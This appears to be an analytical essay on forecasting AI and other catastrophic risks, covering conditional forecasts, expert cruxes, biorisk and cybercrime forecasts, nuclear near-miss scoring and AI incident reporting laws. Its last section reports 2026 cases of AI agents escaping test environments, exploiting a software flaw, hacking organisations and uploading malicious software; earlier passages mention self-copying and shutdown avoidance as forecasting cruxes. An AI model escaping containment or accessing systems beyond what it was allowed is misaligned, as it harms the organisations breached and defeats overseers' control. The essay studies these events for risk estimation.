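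The median answer to Tamay's question has moved a great deal. It was 68% in October 2024, with 226 forecasters, and 45% in March 2025, with 241 forecasters and a range of 13% to 86%. In August 2025 it was 22%, and the latest figure, from 309 forecasters, is 30%. No outcome can show whether 68% or 22% was the better forecast. Only 15 more people had joined by March 2025, when the median had fallen 23 points, so most of that fall must come from changes in the earlier forecasters' answers or in how the site weighted them. A median also moves easily when opinion is split, because few people hold views near the middle.

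The comparison with other hazards has been steadier. The table gives September 2023 forecasts, weighted by forecasters' track records, and unweighted medians from autumn 2024 for the conditional question itself.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Loss of 95% by 2100 | Implied severity ratio | Direct answer, autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% | 65% to 68% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.52% | 0.07% | 5% | 8% |
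| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% | 2% | 5% |

Both methods rate AI as far more severe than the others. The superforecasters of 2022 also thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. A plausible reason is that a nuclear war stops when the missiles run out, while an AI system able to kill 10% of humanity might still be operating afterwards. But this reason applies only to catastrophes caused by hostile AI. If forecasters start to think of engineered pandemics in which AI gave some help, the ratio should fall towards the one for pathogens, even if nobody changes their mind about hostile AI. This could explain some of the fall since 2024.

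Separating the parts also shows which forecast changed. Between June 2022 and September 2023, the weighted forecast of an AI catastrophe doubled, from 3.06% to 6.16%, while the severity ratio hardly moved, from 51% to 55%. In October 2024, the medians were 30% for any catastrophe, 37% for AI as the cause and 68% for a 95% loss, which multiply to 7.5%. More recent figures are 35% for any catastrophe (August 2025), 25% for AI as the cause (from 468 people who answered that question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* by June 2026) and 30% for a 95% loss, which multiply to 2.6%. The dates don't quite match, but most of the drop comes from the severity forecast, which fell by more than half.

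By these figures, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 35% × 25%, or about 9%, so there is about a 91% chance that the severity question will be void and no answers will be scored. If a catastrophe does happen and kills 95% of humanity, probably nobody will score the answers then either.

One commenter on the site pointed out, half in jest, that the best strategy is therefore to give extinction the lowest probability allowed. The conditional question has the same flaw in a milder form. Let s be the chance that someone still keeps score after a 95% loss. A forecaster who believes q then does best by reporting

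p = sq / (sq + 1 − q)

With q at 45% and s at 10%, the best report is about 8%.

Others replied that this isn't worth worrying about because the reward is so remote. One of them estimated a 6% chance that the site exists in 2100, a 1% chance that a given user is alive then, and a 15% chance that such a user would still care, for a combined chance of about one in 10,000. The slightest wish to be accurate outweighs that. The reply seems right about 2100, and its author conceded that the incentive is stronger on questions with nearer deadlines. But if the points are too remote to tempt anyone to lie, they are also too remote to reward careful work, so the 30% depends on the care people take for its own sake.

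### From an indicator to a forecast of harm

A question that resolves in 2101 becomes more useful if something that resolves in 2028 bears on it. Let U be the ultimate harm and C the indicator. A coherent forecaster's beliefs satisfy

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U | not C)

So today's forecast is an average of the two forecasts she expects to hold later. Once she has stated P(U), P(C) and P(U | C), the fourth number follows. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show self-copying and shutdown-avoiding behaviour by 2030, and if it does, she would raise her forecast to 28%. If it doesn't, she must lower it to

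(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 15.7%

The same update in odds form is

odds of U after seeing C = odds of U before × P(C | U) / P(C | not U)

Alice's numbers imply that the behaviour has a 49% chance of appearing in worlds that end in catastrophe and a 31.5% chance in the others. The ratio of these chances is 1.56, so seeing the behaviour would raise her odds of catastrophe from 0.25 to 0.39, which is a probability of 28%. The odds form is a useful check because she has to consider how often the indicator would appear without a catastrophe.

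The value of information (VOI) measures how much she expects to learn from an indicator. One version uses the log score. A forecaster who believes p and reports it has an expected log score of

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

and the value of an indicator is the improvement she expects from seeing it first:

VOI = H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U | C)) − (1 − P(C)) × H(P(U | not C))

For Alice, H is 0.500 now and 0.490 on average once she knows C, so the indicator is worth 0.010 nats. Learning the answer to U itself would be worth the full 0.500, so the indicator provides 2.1% of the maximum possible value. Even that small share would have put the question near the top of the list for the worried half of the participants in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

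An indicator can be evidence about how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, or both, and it helps to know which. The invented cyberattack forecast from earlier gives a 40% chance of an attack costing at least $1 billion and a 12% chance of one costing at least $10 billion. One possible indicator is a single AI-run intrusion that reaches more than 1,000 companies by 2028, assumed here to have a 20% chance of happening.

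| | Indicator seen | Not seen | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $1 billion | 60% | 35% | 40% |
| At least $10 billion | 30% | 7.5% | 12% |
| Second row divided by first | 50% | 21% | 30% |

Seeing the intrusion multiplies the chance of a $10 billion attack by 2.5, with a factor of 1.5 from likelihood and 1.67 from severity. A forecaster who gave only the second row would not have shown this split. The indicator would provide 8.6% of the maximum value for the $10 billion question. That is more than almost anything in the studies below, so real indicators are probably weaker than this one.

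### What would change forecasters' minds

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find good indicators by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters individually for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, then named events that would change their estimate, usually as a path of growing warning signs at three successive dates. The team turned these events into 75 questions with precise rules, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecasts.

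The same eight people also rated the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. The best interview question provided 6.34% of the maximum value, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question, which was about success in aligning superhuman AI.

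That winning question is whether AI will cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response will be ineffectual. The runner-up, at 3.55%, is whether AI systems will take over parts of government by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year. Both events are serious harms, so superforecasters would learn most about a very large harm from a somewhat smaller one. That is reasonable, but it means their best indicators arrive late. The experts were more willing to learn from signs that come before any damage, such as whether AI developers had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

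Eight people is a very small sample, and they made some of the forecasts in a minute or less. The measure also relies on people's predictions of how they would change their minds. Nobody has yet checked whether those predictions are accurate, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030.

Rosenberg and colleagues used the same measure with people who disagreed about AI risk. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but some of them lowered their forecasts because of the public reaction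 to GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

The groups' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. They produced about 250 ideas, and the organisers collected forecasts on the best of them. One of the top cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, on average. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' median forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance.

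Arithmetic explains some of this resistance. Because today's forecast, P(U), is an average of the possible future ones, the chance of ever reaching a forecast of r or more is at most P(U)/r. A sceptic at 0.1% can therefore give herself at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, however open-minded she is. If she thought the chance was higher, her forecast should already be above 0.1%. So a small expected change doesn't show that she is stubborn, and a large change remains possible.

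The groups also wanted different evidence. Worried participants would learn most from the views of respected alignment researchers. If those researchers became less worried, the group's median forecast would be 6%, and otherwise 32%. Sceptics would learn most from whether superforecasters changed their minds. Each side was in effect waiting for its own experts. That is reasonable if those experts will have seen new facts by then, but it doesn't identify which facts to look for. The median person on either side expected to learn nothing from faster near-term economic growth, although it is a popular indicator in public debate.

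Each individual's own best question did better, providing 5.3% of the maximum value for the median worried participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic. Those figures are probably too high, because each is the largest of several dozen answers, many of which took about ten minutes, and the largest of many rough guesses tends to be an overestimate by chance.

Both projects also used extinction, or something close to it, as the ultimate question. Answers to that question mix likelihood with severity, so neither study shows which of them a crux would change. Asking the same people for a second conditional forecast, on a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, would have been enough to separate the two.

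### A condition that came true early

Using a conditional forecast isn't as simple as reading off the matching number when the condition comes true, as a study of biological risk shows. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, and 1.5% if a language model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

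Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. In April 2025 the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found that OpenAI's model o3 already met the condition. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now outperform human experts on the test.

The experts' statements seem to imply that the risk has now risen to 1.5% a year. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute's longer account, specifies that the scenario was a test result in the first quarter of 2026, and models had passed by then. The experts' numbers were also consistent only if they gave that result less than a 20% chance, since 20% × 1.5% equals their entire overall estimate of 0.3%. The result surprised them, so it ought to change their estimates.

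A later survey suggests that o3's pass didn't move forecasts anywhere near 1.5%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3 had passed. The median was still 0.3%, even for a slightly broader event that also included $1 trillion in damage. The panel was different, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone contradicted themselves. The middle half of the answers also ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, so the median hides wide disagreement. Still, a reader who had taken the 1.5% at face value would have had an estimate five times the later panel's median.

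One likely explanation is that people who imagined a model passing the test in the 2030s also imagined other advances, such as AI that could guide an amateur through the laboratory work. A model passed the test without all of that. Rosenberg and colleagues had noticed the same difficulty with their cruxes. People who think AI is dangerous picture an alarming "yes", while sceptics picture one that only technically meets the rules.

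In a randomised trial, Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others could also use mid-2025 language models, in some cases without their biosecurity safeguards. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. The median forecasts were 12% for the internet group and 27% for the group with models. The actual shares were 6.6% and 5.2% respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

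After seeing this, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecasts of an outbreak, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also forecast the risk if a repeat with newer models had different results. Their median was 0.3% if 5% of the model users succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. A scale like this is more useful than a single pass mark because it still provides a forecast when an indicator turns out a little higher or lower than expected. The trial covers only models from mid-2025, so repeating it with current ones would be far more useful than further debate about the old result.

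None of these forecasts covers how severe an epidemic would be once it passed 100,000 deaths, so they can't show whether the experts expected AI to make epidemics larger or only more frequent. Forecasts for a second threshold under each condition, say 10 million deaths, would have shown this.

### Cybercrime losses do resolve

LEAP's forecasts of annual cybercrime losses reported to the FBI will resolve within a few years. Morris, in *FBI Cybercrime Report Reveals $20.8 Billion Lost in 2025*, gives the 2025 starting point as $20.877 billion from 1,008,597 complaints. The Forecasting Research Institute gives $10.3 billion for 2022, so reported losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. The table compares the median expert's forecasts with a continuation of that growth.

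| Year | Slow AI progress | Growth of 27% a year | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $26 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $42 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $86 billion | $70 billion |

By 2031 the simple trend is above the experts' median forecast even for rapid AI progress, so they must expect the growth of recent years to slow however fast AI advances. It may, since three years is a short basis for a trend and companies do respond to losses. But if the total for 2031 is near $86 billion, the experts will have underestimated the losses under either scenario, and it would be a mistake to credit them with foreseeing rapid AI progress.

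The scenarios are also conditions, so a forecast is void if its scenario doesn't occur. "Slow" and "rapid" describe the state of AI in 2030, so an evaluator can't know which column to score until then, even though the FBI's total for 2026 should be out in 2027. If progress ends up between the two descriptions, neither column counts. Forecasters could have avoided both problems by also giving an unconditional forecast for each year.

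Total losses are also the number of complaints times the average loss per complaint, which was about $20,700 in 2025. If losses double by 2029, criminals may have reached twice as many people or taken twice as much from each, and only the second is a change in severity. The FBI publishes both numbers, so the next survey could include separate questions about them with little extra effort.

The annual totals can't test anyone's view of catastrophe. Suppose one person gives a 2% chance to a $100 billion attack in a given year and another gives it 0.02%. A year without one favours the second person's forecast by a factor of 0.9998/0.98, or 1.02. The two could agree on every total up to 2031 and still disagree a hundredfold about the attack. Such an attack might also not show up properly in the data, which come from individual victims filling in a complaint form. A hospital chain or a power company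 that lost billions might report to its lawyers and insurers instead.

The forecasts also don't determine how likely very large totals are. For 2031 with rapid progress, the panel's median is $70 billion and its upper quartile is $93 billion. A log-normal curve through those two points gives a 0.6% chance of a total above $200 billion. A curve through the same points, but with a power-law tail above $93 billion and an exponent of 1.5, gives an 8% chance. Even if the panel's medians and quartiles were perfectly calibrated for decades, we couldn't tell from that record which of these curves to believe.

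### A conditional forecast is not a causal claim

The forecasts in the last row of the table compare two kinds of future, which may differ in more than the speed of AI. They therefore don't show that slowing AI down would save $24 billion a year.

Suppose oversight of technology turns out lax or strict with equal probability. Under lax oversight, AI progress has an 80% chance of being rapid and annual cybercrime losses are $80 billion. Under strict oversight, rapid progress has a 20% chance and losses are $40 billion. The speed of AI has no effect on losses at all. Expected losses given rapid progress are

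0.8 × $80 billion + 0.2 × $40 billion = $72 billion

and given slow progress they are $48 billion. That is nearly the gap the experts forecast, in a world where slowing AI would save nothing. In reality faster AI probably does help criminals, as many of the panelists argued, but the size of the gap can't show how much.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that most of their participants answered in this broader sense, taking a condition as a sign of what else must be true. In their example, a new AI law might make the world safer, yet a forecaster could reasonably become more worried on hearing that it had passed, because governments may act only after something frightening. McCaslin and colleagues likewise didn't require the links in their trees to be causal. This is fine for early warnings, since an indicator can help predict a harm without causing it. But choosing a policy depends on what the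 policy would cause, so the question has to ask about that explicitly, for example by asking what would happen if a lottery decided whether the law passed.

The biological risk study came closer to a causal question. The institute's experts estimated the annual risk at 1.25%, assuming that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that companies kept their models closed and guarded against misuse, and that DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. AI capability was the same in both cases, so the difference mostly reflects the safeguards, although a society that adopts such rules may also take other precautions.

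Forecasts are also harder to score once a government acts on them. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use the example of Covid-19. A forecast of many infections leads to social distancing, which makes the forecast wrong. A forecaster can avoid this problem by making two conditional forecasts, one of many infections without distancing and one of few infections with it. Both can be right, but only one gets tested. Boeken and colleagues distinguish a forecast that is correct for conditions that can occur from one that is also correct for conditions that won't occur given the forecast. They prove that the usual proper scores generally fail to ensure even honest answers when the forecast influences events.

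Suppose an agency must choose between two safety rules and always picks the one with the lower forecast risk of a serious accident. A forecaster believes the risk is 40% under rule A and 90% under rule B. If she reports those numbers, the agency picks A, and her expected Brier score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If she instead reports 95% for A, the agency picks B, and her expected score improves to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 (lower is better). Her false forecast for A is never scored, because the agency never tries A. She therefore gets a better score by steering the agency to the more dangerous rule, where accidents are easier to predict.

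*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the known remedy: leave every option some chance of being chosen, so that any forecast might be tested. The scoring must then give more weight to choices that were unlikely. This works for designing a website, but it is hard to imagine a government adopting the worse safety rule for advanced AI one time in a hundred to give its forecasters a reason to be honest. A more practical precaution is to collect conditional forecasts from people who don't expect any single decision to depend on their answers.

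### Does short-run accuracy vouch for long-run judgement?

Even if indicators can't settle the large questions, they might at least show which forecasters are worth listening to. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that the field suffers from slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". The 2022 tournament was a chance to see how far this approach could go despite these problems, because the same people answered short-range questions and gave probabilities of catastrophe by 2100.

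The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. AI had progressed faster than either group expected. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
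| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the log score, the experts lead by about 4.2 nats over the four outcomes, which means their forecasts made the whole set about 65 times as probable. But all four outcomes depend on how fast language models improved in general, so they are closer to one surprise than to four, and the lead is less decisive than it would be if they were independent.

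The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were nearly equal in accuracy. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual in either group failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the rule that extends the trend.

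The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on long-run risk, for AI or for the other hazards.

This result supports only limited conclusions. With 169 participants, chance can produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, and a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, which pulls any real correlation towards zero. Few of the questions concerned AI, so someone with excellent judgement about AI and poor judgement about hydrogen would look average. People on both sides like to claim that those with the better record share their view of the risk. The result does count against that claim, since the record so far supports neither side.

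The skill the tournament measured also differs from the skill a severity forecast needs. Predicting a benchmark score requires judging how fast a technology will improve. The number of people an AI disaster would kill depends on hospitals, supply chains, how governments react and the behaviour of systems that don't exist yet. A forecaster could be excellent at predicting benchmark scores and still be very bad at estimating deaths, and the resolved questions offer almost no way to detect this.

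More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, as do most of the cruxes from the adversarial project. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much those results should change anyone's views about 2100. A few of the 2030 questions are about harm. One asks how many international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths will have been declared, and both groups predicted about two. The question only counts emergencies above a fixed size, so a forecaster can get it exactly right without any idea how large the worst of them could have been.

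## Learning from near misses

Forecasters already have some evidence about AI accidents from near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not, because a barrier held or by luck. A near miss shows which barriers failed, so a record of near misses is direct evidence about the event rate. They are much weaker evidence of severity, because there is no loss to measure. If a car skids across a motorway and stops a metre from a coach, we learn something about how often cars skid there. To estimate how many people would have died, we need a model of the crash that accounts for the car's speed, the coach's strength and how full it was.

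### How the nuclear industry scores a near miss

The best-documented method is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s Accident Sequence Precursor programme. It began in 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). A precursor is an event that could have been part of a sequence leading to core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and starts to melt. The programme has four steps.

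1. Collect reports. The law requires plants to report any failure or degradation of a safety function. The NRC has inspectors at every plant, and Sattison calls compliance virtually absolute. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 165 reports for that year.

2. Screen them. Analysts set aside 141 of the 165 and looked more closely at the other 24.

3. Give each remaining event a probability. If something upset the reactor, such as a loss of power from the grid, analysts calculate the chance that core damage would follow. If equipment was merely out of order, they calculate how much this raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the usual threshold for a precursor is one in a million. One reactor at the South Texas plant lost grid power in July 2024 and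 scored 4 in a million. Ten events qualified that year, one of which came from an inspection and not from a plant's report.

4. Add up the probabilities and divide by the reactor-years of operation. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) describes an index of this kind, which also counts a long-lasting fault again in each full year that it existed.

In symbols, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, write the estimate as

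core damage rate ≈ (sum of conditional probabilities) / (reactor-years)

The 1985 precursors are a convenient example because Sattison lists how many fell into each probability range. The table uses a rough midpoint for each range, except for the largest event, where it uses the NRC's figure of 1 in 100.

| Conditional probability | Precursors | Value used | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or more | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0100 |
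| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.0030 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 0.0003 | 0.0024 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 14 | 0.00003 | 0.0004 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 39 | 0.000003 or less | under 0.0001 |

The total is about 0.016 a year, or one core damage accident in the United States every 63 years. With roughly 90 American reactors running at the time, that is 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

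A single event, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in June 1985, contributes more than 60% of the total. The plant lost its main supply of cooling water to the steam generators, and an operator's mistake then cut off the emergency supply, which the crew restored in time. Similarly, two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65% of the total risk. Near-miss probabilities are therefore heavy-tailed in much the same way as losses, and a modest error in one of them can outweigh everything else in the sum.

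### Counting the same accident twice

The sum also overestimates the rate of severe core damage, as Johnson and Rasmuson (1996) show in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*. An invented plant design shows one way this can happen.

Suppose a reactor of this design loses grid power once every 20 years, and its only backup generator is out of order 1% of the time. The core is damaged if both happen at once. In 1,000 reactor-years there are 50 power losses, so the expected number of accidents is 50 × 1% = 0.5.

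An analyst who scores the 50 power losses gives each a 1% chance of core damage, which adds up to 0.5 expected accidents. The generators are also out of order for 10 of the 1,000 years, say in 100 spells of a tenth of a year each. At 0.05 power losses a year, each spell has a 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% chance of coinciding with one, so scoring the spells adds another 0.5. The total of 1.0 is twice the true figure because the analyst has counted the same possible accidents under both power losses and generator outages.

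Actual accidents cause a similar problem. The NRC gave Three Mile Island a conditional probability of 1 because core damage occurred. Wheatley and colleagues object that a valve that stuck open that day might have closed, so the same circumstances wouldn't always have led to core damage.

Statisticians have proposed several corrections, and *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares three alternatives with the simple sum for 1990 to 1993. The comparison can't show which is most accurate, because nobody knows the true rate.

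### Testing a model with its own numbers

The NRC calculates the probabilities of near misses with risk models, so near misses are not an independent check on models of that kind. If a model leaves out a way for an accident to develop, it will also underestimate how close a near miss came to that accident. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models had not captured 30% of the non-negligible American precursors from 2000 to 2010.

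The check isn't circular, though, because an event that analysts can't place anywhere in their model proves that the model is missing something. They could hardly discover that gap by rereading it. Sattison lists finding such gaps among the main reasons for having a precursor programme.

Changes to the models also make trends hard to identify. Analysts used the same process to estimate the rate of core damage for 1969 to 1979 (2.3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year) and for 1980 to 1981 (1.6 × 10⁻⁴). After that, the NRC revised its models and selection rules so often that Sattison thinks it would be inappropriate to infer overall trends from the reports.

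The biggest limitation for studying severity is that the calculation stops at core damage. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program and Operating Experience (OpE) Program*, the programme generally doesn't assess whether the containment building would hold or what would happen after the core was damaged. Three Mile Island released little radiation and Chernobyl released a great deal, but each would count as one core damage accident.

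Wheatley and colleagues have to take the size of the harm from a separate study of what accidents cost. They multiply its mean of about $100 billion per accident by a cautious rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, which gives $10 million per reactor-year, or about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rate is consistent with their analysis of precursors, but near misses can't show whether the cost estimate is wrong, even by a factor of ten.

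### How much worse could it have been?

Gordon Woo, an analyst at the catastrophe-modelling firm Risk Management Solutions, has a method aimed more directly at severity. In *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events*, Woo (2019) looks for disasters missing from the historical record by imagining how past events could have turned out worse. Psychologists call these imagined outcomes downward counterfactuals. Woo uses them because of the shortage of data discussed earlier. In many regions, reliable weather records cover only a few decades. In *Downward counterfactual insights into weather extremes*, Woo (2022) considers this often inadequate for applying extreme value theory to rare events.

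The tsunami of March 2011 led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. It also flooded the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant, which had four reactors. Wheatley and colleagues report that Daini avoided core damage because one of its four external power lines survived and its staff did outstanding work.

The analyst changes one thing at a time and estimates how likely each change was. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that the last power line had a one in three chance of also failing, and that without it the staff would have had an even chance of saving the plant. The chance of losing Daini would then have been one in six, and if all four of its reactors had melted, the total would have been seven meltdowns instead of three. The historical record contains no accident with seven meltdowns, but this exercise gives the analyst a reason to include one in the severity distribution.

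The method is good at finding extreme outcomes but would give a misleading estimate of the average. Daiichi could also have been luckier. If it had a one in three chance of keeping enough power to avoid any meltdown, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| Version of events | Meltdowns | Worse versions only | Better and worse versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both plants saved | 0 | – | 1/3 |
| What happened | 3 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
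| Both plants lost | 7 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Mean | | 3.7 | 2.7 |

An analyst who considers only worse versions of the event gets a mean above the actual outcome, while one who considers better versions too gets a mean below it. We should expect this for an event that people study because it turned out badly. Both columns give seven meltdowns a one in six chance.

The probabilities are the weak point, because nobody can rerun 2011 to check them. The search also has no natural limit, because enough changes can turn any event into a catastrophe. It seems sensible to allow only a few changes, publish a probability for each, and have someone else estimate them independently. The exercise can be useful for planning even without probabilities. *Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades* uses PG&E, a Californian utility that went bankrupt after the Camp Fire of 2018, to argue that imagining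 worse versions of near misses can speed up safety decisions that companies might otherwise put off.

### What AI incident records contain

AI has nothing like the NRC's collection of reports, but the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, usefully distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or damage to property. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

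Near misses are therefore only one kind of hazard. A newly discovered weakness in a chatbot, for example, can be a hazard before anyone has exploited it or any barrier has failed. A count of hazards is too broad to use as a count of near misses, so a forecaster would need to sort the hazards by which barriers, if any, failed.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection compiled largely from news stories, includes both alleged harms and near harms. Stanford's AI Index used it to count 233 incidents in 2024. Changes in this count reflect changes in journalists' interest and in the work of the people who enter the reports, as well as changes in harm. About half of the reports come from one person.

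Severity codes, such as those on MIT's five-level scale, add another source of error. A scale of actual harm puts a near miss at the bottom, even if it almost killed a thousand people, so a database needs a separate code for potential harm, and assigning that code takes much more judgement.

When severe incidents are rare, even a small error rate can mean that most incidents labeled severe are mistakes. Suppose a database contains 1,000 minor incidents and five severe ones, and coders wrongly label 1% of the minor ones as severe. They will record about 15 severe incidents, two-thirds of which are mistakes. Having two people code every incident would show how often they disagree, but the most useful check is to review every incident given the highest severity rating.

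Experienced raters can also reach different results because they are answering different questions. After a transformer failed at the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois in 2017, the precursor programme put the chance of core damage at 8 in a million. Another NRC programme, which rates an operator's mistakes one at a time, gave two mistakes connected with the failure its lowest rating, for risks below one in a million. Someone who combined the two sets of ratings without knowing that they answer different questions would think the raters were unreliable.

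### What companies have to report

Laws on AI incidents mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models goes somewhat further. It sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and companies that report a serious incident under the code should include any relevant data on near misses. But an ordinary near miss doesn't require its own report.

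California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to elicit that behaviour. Developers generally have 15 days to report an incident.

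New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, was broader and would have covered events such as the escape of a model's weights or a critical failure of safety controls, if they were evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments replaced this with a definition close to California's, with a 72-hour reporting deadline. That was a loss for severity forecasting, because a precursor programme needs data on failed controls, just as nuclear plants have to report a failed safety system even if nothing else goes wrong.

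### The agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and reached other organisations' systems. *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained access to three organisations.

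These events did some harm, so they are near misses only compared with a larger harm. Horne (2026), in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*, reports that one of Anthropic's models uploaded malicious software, which ran on 15 systems before it was removed. Horne also reports that OpenAI's models got out by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, while Anthropic described its own cases as a failure of containment. The OpenAI case is therefore evidence about how often an agent can defeat working isolation, while Anthropic's cases are mainly evidence about how often people fail to isolate an agent properly and what the agent does then.

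To turn these cases into a rate, a forecaster needs to know how many tests the companies ran. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five known cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Five cases in 10,000 comparable tests would be a rate of one in 2,000, while five in a million would be one in 200,000.

The only incident count with a denominator comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Cross reports that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of the institute's 122 test runs, or 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) identifies the models involved as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Security tests give agents unusual opportunities and reasons to break into systems, so 8% is not an estimate for everyday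 use.

Someone who wanted to estimate how bad such an event could have become would need to ask:

- What could the agent do on the systems it reached? Reading files is very different from being able to change or delete them.
- What did the 15 systems do, and how many other organisations relied on them?
- Could the malicious software have spread further without the agent?
- How long did each intrusion last before anyone noticed?
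- What ended it? The agent may have stopped by itself, a security system may have blocked it, or the test may simply have run out of time.

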